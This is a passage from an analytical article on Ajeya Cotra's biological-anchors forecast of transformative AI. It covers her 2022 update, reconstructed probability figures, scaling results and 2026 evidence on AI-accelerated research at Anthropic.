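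Scott Alexander also suggests there that Cotra might have taken very early dates more seriously if she had entered growth rates as ranges instead of single numbers, a criticism he credits to Hobbhahn. For 2036 the effect would have been fairly small, much smaller than that of a mistaken central estimate. Giving reachable compute a standard deviation of one order of magnitude adds about half a percentage point to the reconstruction's figure, and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude adds about two points.

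### Roodman's objection to averaging

All of these reruns average the anchors. David Roodman, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, questioned this step when he reviewed a draft in April 2020. He argued that the anchors contradict each other even though they are all supposed to measure the same thing, the computation needed to train a transformative model, and that averaging them ignores the information that they should agree.

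If several uncertain measurements concern one quantity, the standard Bayesian method is to multiply their probability distributions together and rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%. For independent bell curves this gives another bell curve. Its centre is an average of the original centres, with narrower curves counting for more, and its width follows from this formula:

**1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …**

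Here σ is the standard deviation of the combined curve, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are those of the originals.

Suppose one estimate of the training requirement is centred on 10²⁸ FLOP and another on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Averaging them equally gives a distribution with two humps and a 25% chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough. Multiplying them gives one hump centred on 10³³, with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders of magnitude and a chance of about 1% that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough. Most of the probability is then in a region that is not especially likely under either estimate. Roodman calls this result weird but explains that the region is the least unlikely place for the answer if both estimates contain some truth.

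Applying multiplication to the six anchors in the reconstruction gives a median of about 4 × 10³³ FLOP and a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude. The 2036 figure falls from 20% to between 2% and 5%, and the 2030 figure from 8% to well under 0.1%. If at least one anchor is right, the chance that the requirement is above 10³⁸ FLOP also falls, from 23% with averaging to less than 0.1% with multiplication.

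Multiplication makes sense for combining two measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers in one room. It makes less sense for Cotra's anchors, which are closer to rival hypotheses. The short and long horizon anchors cannot both describe the minimum requirement, and the truth need not be halfway between them. Averaging is the right way to combine hypotheses of this kind, so the drop to 2–5% under multiplication is not a good reason to lower the forecast.

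Most of the collapse comes from counting six related guesses as six independent measurements, when several rely on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. A weighted geometric average also multiplies the curves, but first raises each one to the power of its weight, so that they count as one measurement together. With Cotra's weights, this gives between 15% and 18% for 2036 after setting aside 10% for the possibility that no anchor is right, which is close to the ordinary average.

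Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors rather than multiply the distributions mechanically, and he came to favour a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a network learns its parameters, much as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers search for a good design, as evolution did, and each complete training run is one step in that search. This framework would remove the need to divide weight between the lifetime and evolution anchors. One human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution took about 10⁴¹, so forecasters would instead have to estimate how much of that 10¹⁷-fold difference researchers can avoid by searching for designs more efficiently than natural selection did.

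## Why did Cotra's figure for 2036 rise from 15% to 35% in 2022?

The most important reason, according to Cotra, is that she came to expect transformative AI soon after AI could do most AI research, which is easier than doing almost all remote work. She also thought short training examples might be enough to teach a model to do that research, and she found that a dollar buys almost ten times as much computation as her report had estimated. She attributes the changes largely to further thought and conversations with other people.

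### The old and new figures

Cotra published the new figures in August 2022, about two years after she finished most of the work on the report.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2030 | about 8% (the model's figure) | 15% |
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability of TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year the probability reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |
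| Year the probability reaches 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

The 2022 figures are Cotra's personal probabilities. She didn't publish a rerun of the model or say how much each reason contributed to the 20-percentage-point rise. She expected the numbers to be "pretty volatile", and they kept changing. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with two other forecasters, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

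The later parts of the forecast moved by more years than the early ones. The 10% mark moved six years earlier, the median ten and the 60% mark fourteen. This also made the forecast narrower, as the gap between the 10% and 60% marks shrank from 32 years to 24.

Cotra measures the size of the change in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

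**(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 ÷ 0.176 = 3.05**

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, so Cotra judged what she had seen and worked out since 2020 to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.5.

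Evidence that triples the odds is moderate, and the resulting probability depends on the starting one. In 2020 Cotra considered anything from 2% to 45% defensible for 2036. Accepting the whole update would raise 2% to 6% and 45% to 71%.

### A lower bar for the first transformative model

When she wrote the report, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Such a model would in effect give the world far more scientists, whose discoveries would speed up economic growth. By 2022 she thought a model would only have to do most of the work of machine learning research and engineering, well enough to make AI progress many times faster. The resulting better systems could then take over the rest of science. She credits Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, with discussion of this point.

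TAI still means a tenfold speed-up of growth, but Cotra changed her view of how capable an AI has to be to cause it. In her simplified example, human researchers are ten years of work away from building an AI scientist. If they suddenly got AI developers that made the field ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year.

Automating AI development alone should be easier than automating every field, which lowers the training requirement in the model. Cotra expected the network to be "appreciably smaller", though she didn't say by how much, and she thought AI development was especially easy to learn from short examples. Under her training formula, a network a tenth of the size takes about one-sixtieth of the computation to train. That reduction alone raises the reconstructed figure for 2036 from 20% to nearly 30%.

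One reader objected that Cotra was treating human labour as the main limit on AI research. Experiments, especially the large ones that tend to produce the best results, also need computation, and AI systems doing the research would have to wait for them just as people do. Suppose researchers spent half of the ten years in Cotra's example waiting for experiments, and AI sped up only the other half. The work would take five and a half years instead of one. The feedback loop would be much weaker, but it would still bring TAI forward by several years.

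Another reader asked whether the ability to automate AI development was the kind of "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra said she didn't expect anyone to stumble upon. Cotra replied that coding models already helped with small parts of a researcher's work and would take on more complex parts over time, perhaps quickly, but that the full ability wouldn't appear all at once.

Cotra also still doubted that TAI would be cheap. She put roughly a 15% chance on it costing less than $10 billion to train, and a similar chance on its developer being worth less than 2% of what the biggest technology companies are worth.

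### Short training examples

In 2020, Cotra expected long training examples mainly because of meta-learning, which led her to a median horizon of several subjective hours.

She saw little evidence by 2022 that this kind of training was cheaper than she had thought. People had pointed her to language models that could continue a pattern after seeing a few examples of it, such as English sentences followed by French translations. But a bilingual person would see that pattern almost at once, so the model was learning something very short. Others cited EfficientZero, a program that learned video games from about two hours of play each. Cotra answered that the program had spent those hours working out what the controls did and what could kill the player, which a person picks up in 15 to 60 seconds. (A reader thought this unfair, because the person arrives with years of experience of moving objects.)

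Cotra said she would change her mind if, for example, a model trained on many games could play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. Another example was a model that handled language well after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Cotra became less convinced that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills efficiently. An AI that develops software might get by on what it had already learned, because it would have so much to learn from: public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises that slightly smaller models could write. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

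Machine learning is also suited to trial and error. A fairly simple model could propose many small changes to a network's design or training method and test them automatically. One reader accepted that this would produce some progress but doubted that small changes would be enough to automate science, because a really new learning algorithm is much harder to search for. Cotra's argument depends on the small changes adding up to a large acceleration, and in 2022 there was little evidence on whether they would.

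Her new view led her to add an anchor called "GPT-N", after OpenAI's series of language models. It is the computation required for "just scaling up language models to brain-ish sizes". The developer might still train the model further with rewards, as long as that took far less data than the original training. A language model gets feedback about once every subjective second, compared with a median of once every 32 subjective seconds for the old short horizon anchor.

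Cotra put "significant weight" on GPT-N without giving a number. The saving from a shorter horizon is easier to estimate, because training computation is proportional to the horizon. Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report summarises the neural network requirement as H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds. Shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of 32, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

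### Research that speeds itself up

Cotra's report had extended past trends in chip prices and algorithms without accounting for their causes. Shulman suggested treating progress as dependent on how much money and effort go into research. If AI products earn a lot of money before TAI arrives, companies will probably invest more in chips and algorithms than the past trends reflect, so both should improve faster. AI systems that do part of the research would add effort beyond what companies could get by hiring people.

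This reason changes the growth rates in the affordability half of the model, but Cotra didn't publish new ones. Tom Davidson, whose research she credits, later worked out the idea in an Open Philanthropy report. The report extends the biological anchors framework to estimate how long AI will take to go from hugely useful to fully human-level.

Faster research would matter more for 2036 than for 2030, because its gains compound and the products that fund it have to come first.

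### Two more years of deep learning

Between 2020 and 2022 deep learning didn't run into any obstacle that more computation couldn't overcome. Cotra said this made her only modestly more confident, since she had expected continued progress. If her combined 80% for the long horizon anchor and the anchors requiring less computation became 85%, and their weights grew in proportion, the reconstructed figure for 2036 would rise by only about one percentage point.

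Some benchmarks had also improved faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra was unsure how much this should count, because her method compares models to brains and offers little guidance about what a model of a given size should be able to do. She illustrates the problem by asking how well a mouse would write code if breeders had selected mice for coding over thousands of years.

A reader who looked at the four benchmarks found that most of the surprise came from two of them: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best results on both combined fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques with a great deal of computation. That supports Cotra's premise that scaling works, but gives less support to the idea that clever AI researchers, human or artificial, could make rapid progress without more computation.

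### Nearly ten times as much computation per dollar

The last of her reasons for shorter timelines corrects a mistake. Cotra had estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Hadshar quotes her three reasons for thinking this too low:

- Her reference chip, the V100, dated from 2018. Its successor, the A100, came out in late 2020 and did two to three times as much per dollar.
- She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies pay two to three times less.
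- She had assumed that training runs get a third of a chip's peak speed. Developers had since reached about half.

Taking the middle of each range gives this correction:

**2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4**

Cotra applied it once, to the starting value. She still assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, which she understood to have been roughly true since 2020. That starting value and rate give the 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that Hadshar lists for 2025.

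This change is the easiest to check, but Cotra ranks it below the others. Her ranking makes sense if the lower bar reduced the training requirement by well over a factor of ten, as using a network a tenth of the size would.

### How much the changes are worth

The next table adds some of these changes to the reconstruction used for the 2020 figures. None of the results are Cotra's. Each distance is the gap between the computation a developer could reach in 2036, measured with 2020 algorithms, and the median requirement of the short horizon anchor. The rows with a one-second horizon apply it to the whole short horizon anchor, as a simple stand-in for GPT-N.

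| Change | Reachable compute in 2036, compared with the short horizon median | Reconstructed figure for 2030 | Reconstructed figure for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 orders of magnitude below | 8% | 20% |
| One-second horizon | 1.2 above | 10% | 23% |
| Hardware correction | 0.7 above | 12% | 26% |
| Both | 2.2 above | 15% | 29% |
| Both, with 15 points of weight moved from the medium to the short horizon anchor | 2.2 above | 20% | 36% |
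| Both, with a network a tenth of the size | 4.0 above | 22% | 40% |

With the hardware correction, a developer reaches the short horizon median in about 2034 instead of about 2037. The one-second horizon brings that date forward again, to about 2030. Fairly ordinary changes can move the 2036 figure so far because the short horizon anchor, the most important one for early dates, already had its median reached only about a year after 2036.

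The reconstruction's figure for the hardware correction is probably a little too high. Ten times as much computation equals about two and a half years of progress at Cotra's rates. The curve in her report rises by about two percentage points a year after 2036, so that progress would add five points, compared with nearly seven in the reconstruction.

The reasons Cotra lists easily account for an increase to 35%. They could support a higher figure, since the last row of the table already reaches 40% without including faster research. But the sizes of the two largest changes, the smaller network and the new weights, are guesses. A reader of Hadshar's later post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, called the training requirement by far the most important input and the most subjective. The reader said that replacing its distribution with a different but reasonable one,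 and changing nothing else, moves the median to about 2030.

Cotra's own figures rise more steeply than the table's. Hers rise 20 points, from 15% in 2030 to 35% in 2036, while the rows that reach at least 35% start at 20% or more and rise only 16 to 18 points. Faster research could explain the difference. With the hardware correction and the one-second horizon, the reconstruction matches her 15% for 2030. It reaches 35% for 2036 if better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets make about six times as much computation available by then as the old trends imply.

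### Chinchilla and the case for longer timelines

Three developments pushed the other way. Cotra thought them much weaker overall than the reasons for shorter timelines.

The most technical reason concerns how much data a network needs. A DeepMind team that included Rae, Vinyals and Sifre (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the data, and that existing large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with the same amount of computation, a quarter of the parameters and four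 times the data.

Cotra's training formula had data growing more slowly than this, in proportion to the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. Changing the power to 1 makes large networks more expensive:

**Extra computation = (increase in parameters)^(1 − 0.8) = (increase in parameters)^0.2**

*Training compute optimal large language models*, an online discussion of the result, considers a transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones. Such a model would need ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated, which would push back TAI forecasts based on the neural network anchors by a few years. Cotra's central estimate of the model's size, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the computation required would rise by a factor of about 4.4. Applying this increase to the three neural network anchors lowers the reconstructed figure for 2036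 by about three percentage points.

Several readers thought the result should shorten timelines. The DeepMind team had found a cheaper way to reach any given level of performance, and developers could still train networks the old way at the old cost. It therefore seemed odd that the result would delay anything.

Cotra answered that the effect depends on what a forecaster holds fixed. Someone who looks at GPT-3 and guesses how much better a model has to get should now expect to need less computation. Her model instead sets the network's size by comparison with a brain, then estimates how much data a network of that size requires. The new result increases that amount.

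Readers then asked why the network's size should stay fixed. An animal can't easily get more data, because it would have to live longer or take in information faster, so animals may have evolved bigger brains than a machine with plenty of data would need. Hobbhahn makes a similar argument for a smaller network. If this argument is right, the DeepMind result favours a network well below brain size, trained on much more data than a person gets in a lifetime.

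One reader disputed that conclusion in a comment on *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), arguing that scaling laws for language models are less general than people assume. The reader reasoned that brains become more capable with orders of magnitude less data, so the current approach may need too much data to ever reach general intelligence. The same reader argued elsewhere that a larger network trained briefly learns faster from new material than a smaller one trained for longer, even if the two are equally capable when training ends.

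The objection to Cotra looks strong on the narrow question of how much computation is needed. Her anchors are supposed to describe the minimum that would work, and Rae and colleagues studied the best way to use a given amount. Finding a better way to use it can't raise the minimum. Their result could raise her estimate only if it showed that a brain-sized network trained on her original amount of data would be less capable than she had thought, and it doesn't show that.

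A shortage of data could still cause delays. One commenter compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text with the report's median requirement of 22 trillion data points, and noted that the new scaling law would raise the requirement further. The commenter added that developers could also use audio, video and human feedback. Another commenter expected researchers to find ways of learning from less data now that they had an incentive to do so.

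Cotra's other two reasons were commercial. She was surprised that companies hadn't done more with language models by 2022. She had expected assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and programming tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex seemed to. Either the models were less impressive than they looked, or turning a capable model into a useful product was harder than she had thought. A reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies were holding models back for fear of a public scandal.

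The stock market had also fallen sharply, which hit technology companies especially hard. Cotra thought this made a $1 billion training run by 2025 "a little less likely".

### Whether the new figures fit together

Readers quickly noticed that the probability in the new forecast rises faster in some periods and slower in others, with the changes coming at odd points. Dividing each increase by the number of years it covers shows this.

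| Period | Percentage points added | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to about 2026 | 10 | about 2.5 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 1 |

It is hard to see why TAI should be twice as likely in a given year before 2026 as in a given year between 2026 and 2030, when developers would have more computation and better algorithms. One commenter called this "really weird" and proposed moving the 10% mark from 2026 to the middle of 2027 or to 2028. If the 10% mark moved to 2028, the forecast would rise by just under two points a year at first, then by 2.5 and then by 3.3. Another commenter got a similar curve by lowering the probability for 2026 to 5%.

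Cotra agreed that the number looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, but added that such intuitions were likely to change from day to day. She had mentioned the 2026 figure only when remarking on how narrow the forecast had become, so she may have given it less thought than the others.

Two readers gave reasons to keep the early bump in Cotra's curve. One suggested that growth in computation might reach its limit before 2026, which would make the bump reasonable. The other thought that if Cotra really felt there was a 10% chance by 2026, she shouldn't disregard that just to make the curve smoother.

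The forecasting model may have contributed to the high early figure, because it gives the chance that a transformative model is affordable, which starts above zero. With the hardware correction and the one-second horizon, the reconstruction already gives about 7% for 2025 and 8% for 2026. Most of that probability comes from the possibility that developers had enough computation all along and lacked something else. A forecast of when TAI arrives has to start at zero on the day of writing, because TAI hadn't arrived yet.

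The fall after 2040 drew similar criticism. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2036, Cotra's figures imply a 23% chance that it arrives in the next four years:

**(50% − 35%) / (100% − 35%) = 23%**

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, Cotra's 2022 probabilities imply only a 20% chance that it will arrive in the next ten years. One commenter would have put that chance much higher.

Cotra defended the general shape of her yearly probabilities. Spending on training was growing quickly from a low base, and each year of rapid growth brings another chance of success. She thought that at some point in the 2040s or 2050s companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing their budgets at the same pace, so the yearly probability would fall. Someone replying to her agreed that growth would slow at some point, but objected that such an abrupt drop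 at 2040 makes sense only if one is fairly sure the slowdown will come around then. Allowing for uncertainty about the date would spread the drop over a longer period.

These repairs would change how the probability is spread before and after 2036, but not the 35% for 2036 itself. The dip before 2030 matters mainly to people deciding what to do about TAI within a few years, who might plan differently for a 5% chance by 2026 than for a 10% chance.

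### Pressures on the forecaster

Cotra names several reasons her judgement might be wrong. The most important reason to think she had changed her forecast too little was concern for her reputation. A large change would make people doubt how reasonable she had been in 2020, so she had an incentive to keep some of her old view.

Other pressures favoured short timelines. Most of Cotra's friends expected TAI soon, and for many of them that belief helped to justify a career devoted to AI risk. Her own choices since 2020 also looked better on the new figures than on the old ones. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have called them too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their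 objections than she perhaps should have been, and that she had spent far more time picturing worlds where AI progresses quickly than slowly.

Cotra's update moved her towards the views of the people around her, and she guessed that it might have brought her close to their median. They may have persuaded her with good arguments, or she may have absorbed their mood, and outsiders can't tell which. The hardware correction doesn't raise this concern because anyone can check a chip's price and speed. Social influence could much more easily have affected the lower bar for transformative AI and the new weight on short examples. These two changes account for a large share of the increase.

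The change had little effect on Open Philanthropy's grants, the original reason for asking about 2036. In theory, a higher probability was a reason to move money from other risks, such as engineered pandemics, to AI. But Cotra wrote that the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI risk at the old probability but lacked the capacity to find and evaluate more grants. She expected the biggest practical effect to be that she would be "more forceful and less sheepish" about the urgency of the problem when she tried to recruit people to work on AI safety or policy.

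## Have the assumptions behind the early probability held up?

Cotra's estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2025 was close, but algorithms have improved several times faster than she assumed. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises the reconstructed probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 20% to between 30% and 65%, depending on how much further algorithms can improve. Recent training runs have not transformed the economy, which lowers the probability again.

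### Prices and budgets

Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with predictions that superforecasters made in 2022. The table adds what has happened since, mostly from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 3 |
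| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | about $400 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2–2.5 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The range in the first row comes from two methods. The first starts from GPT-4's training run, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, by Epoch AI's estimate, cost $50 million in 2022. A dollar therefore bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP three years earlier than Cotra expected. If hardware has since become 35–60% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI's trends suggest, a dollar bought between 1 × 10¹⁸ and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. The second method, Hadshar's, extrapolates from the chip with the best performance for its price and gives 6 × 10¹⁸. Real training runs never reach a chip's top speed, which probably explains part of the gap.

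Cotra's corrected figure from 2022, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, falls inside this range. In the reconstruction, the low end raises the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 20% to 22%, and the high end raises it to 28%.

Cotra's spending forecast was too high at first. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. She expected the figure to reach $1 billion by 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost $400 million. Her forecast also covered unreleased models, which she expected to cost more, so she may have been off by less than these differences. OpenAI could have paid for a $1 billion run, since it spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024.

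Starting from $400 million lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 17%. But budgets have been growing 2.5-fold a year, while Cotra assumed only about 1.4-fold after 2025. Companies can't keep up the faster pace until 2036, because a single run would then cost more than $9 trillion. If they keep it up until 2030 and then double their spending every two years, the largest run costs $39 billion in 2030 and about $310 billion in 2036, just under Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP. This spending path raises the probability to 25%.

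The superforecasters did much worse on spending. GPT-4 had passed their 2024 estimate by 2022, and one of their most aggressive forecasts for 2030 was only $250 million. One critic found this baffling, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing power. Another reader pointed out in the forecasters' defence that they made these predictions before ChatGPT came out.

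Hadshar reviewed the comparison in 2023 and expected Cotra to be closer on hardware and spending and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. The data support her on all three, though both Cotra and the superforecasters predicted far slower progress on algorithms than occurred. Her own compromise inputs gave a 53% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%.

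Cotra overestimated how much developers would spend in 2025 and underestimated how much computation each dollar would buy, so her errors partly cancel. Her inputs imply that the largest training run that year would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

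If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing about fourfold a year, it will reach 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031. Cotra's inputs imply a run of that size in 2036.

### Algorithmic progress

Better training techniques and data cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it halves in less than eight months. Cotra assumed it would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, which is an efficiency improvement of only 22–41% a year.

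Most of the evidence she had in 2020 pointed to faster progress than this. The image-classification study she relied on gave a halving time of 16 months. It also reported that the running time of programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Paul Christiano read an older survey of six fields as giving halving times of 13 to 36 months.

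Cotra lengthened these halving times because she expected slower progress on a transformative task, which might require advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step. If she had kept the 16 months, the reconstruction would have given about 27% for 2036. Research soon found faster progress even on image classification, with a halving time of nine months.

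*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the mistake mainly to the choice of image classification as the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements there, while the most advanced AI systems still had a lot of room to improve. By the paper's figures, computation adjusted for better algorithms has grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. According to the reconstruction, she expected even slower growth after 2025, between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year.

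The limits she set on algorithmic progress now matter as much as the rates she assumed. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the 2020 requirement by a factor of at most 100 for the lifetime and short horizon anchors, and 1,000 for the medium horizon and genome anchors. She meant these limits to cover the whole century, but if algorithms had improved threefold every year from 2020, developers would have reached the 100-fold limit during 2024 and the 1,000-fold limit during 2026.

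If the limits are right, no further algorithmic gains are possible on those anchors, and the reconstructed probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 30%. If threefold progress continues from 2025 until 2036, the probability is 49%. Counting the progress made between 2020 and 2025 as well raises it to 65%.

The limits look too tight, since developers have kept finding improvements after supposedly reaching them. Even so, 65% requires the current rate to last another decade. It also requires progress on today's models to carry over to a transformative model, which Cotra doubted.

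### Large training runs without a transformation

The lifetime anchor's median is 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok-3 exceeded. One outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, is about 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate is based on Anthropic's total computing power, and its author calls it speculation, but it fits the long-run trend.

Those figures leave out better algorithms. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress for this anchor, a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still below the median. At threefold progress a year, it is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 70 times the median. Even if progress stops at Cotra's limit, the run is equivalent to ten times the median. So developers have probably passed the lifetime median already, several years before the 2029 date her inputs imply, and the economy has not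 been transformed.

In 2020, Cotra's adjustment for already affordable compute started from AlphaStar and removed 30% of the original lifetime distribution and 5% of the short horizon distribution. Starting from Grok-3 instead removes 60% and 21%. If the adjustment also counts five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, it removes 81% and 43%, along with 13% of the medium horizon distribution.

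The next table shows how this affects the 2036 figure. The last column also lowers each anchor's weight in proportion to the additional probability it loses, which Cotra did by hand in 2020. All three rows keep her original prices and budgets.

| Algorithmic progress | Reconstructed 2036 figure | After repeating the adjustment | With weights lowered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 rates | 20% | 15% | 14% |
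| Threefold a year, up to her limits | 30% | 19% | 16% |
| Threefold a year since 2020, without limits | 65% | 63% | 58% |

The adjustment cancels nearly all of the increase from faster algorithms if Cotra's limits apply. It makes little difference without those limits, because by 2036 developers can afford far more than the amounts the adjustment rules out.

How strongly to apply the adjustment depends on AI's current effect on the economy. Cotra defended it partly by arguing that a cheap transformative model would have meant an absurdly sudden jump in AI's economic value. Such a jump looks less absurd today, because that value would no longer have to rise from almost nothing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing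 at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

Businesses have also had little time to use the newest models. Slow adoption doesn't disqualify a model under Cotra's definition, so weak growth a few months after a release is only weak evidence against the model being transformative. GPT-4 is a fairer test because businesses have had it since 2023. Even at threefold progress, its training run was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Starting the adjustment there removes about as much as starting it at Grok-3's raw 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller of the two cuts, which removes 60% of the lifetime distribution and about a fifth of the short horizon one, therefore seems better supported.

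### AI research at Anthropic

In 2022 Cotra set a lower standard for the first transformative model, which now only had to be able to do most AI research and make AI progress many times faster. The best evidence on how close AI is to that standard is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

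METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

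METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling of progress could still mean that AI is doing a very large share of the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up in researchers' labour. Researchers improve algorithms, but capabilities also grow because training runs get bigger. If only the algorithmic part speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. With the growth rates that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives, 3.6-fold a year for computation and threefold for algorithms, the calculation in natural logarithms is:

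**(2 × (1.28 + 1.10) − 1.28) / 1.10 ≈ 3.2**

Cotra's own estimate is a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate of the increase in labour to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

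A reader objected to Cotra's 2022 update that waiting for experiments would slow AI developers down, and these numbers support that objection. Her new estimate is that a tenfold gain in labour roughly doubles the pace of progress, so the ten years of work in her 2022 example would take about five years instead of one.

AI had not passed the lower bar by October 2026 if "many times faster" refers to overall progress, but it may have if the phrase refers to how fast the researchers can work.

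Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's results that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

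Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all of them expect an AI in 2027 that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. They give a 35–65% chance that, by the end of that year, AI will also match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

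Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. His stronger point is that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report contains no evidence on the next step, from automated AI research to AI that excels at everything else. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, because data outside AI research may be hard to collect.

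Cotra's original definition of TAI requires that step and more. World output would have to be able to grow by 20–30% a year, and neither METR's report nor AI companies' revenue shows that existing models could cause such growth. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argues that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI very early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late. Ege Erdil's forecasts show a similar gap. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

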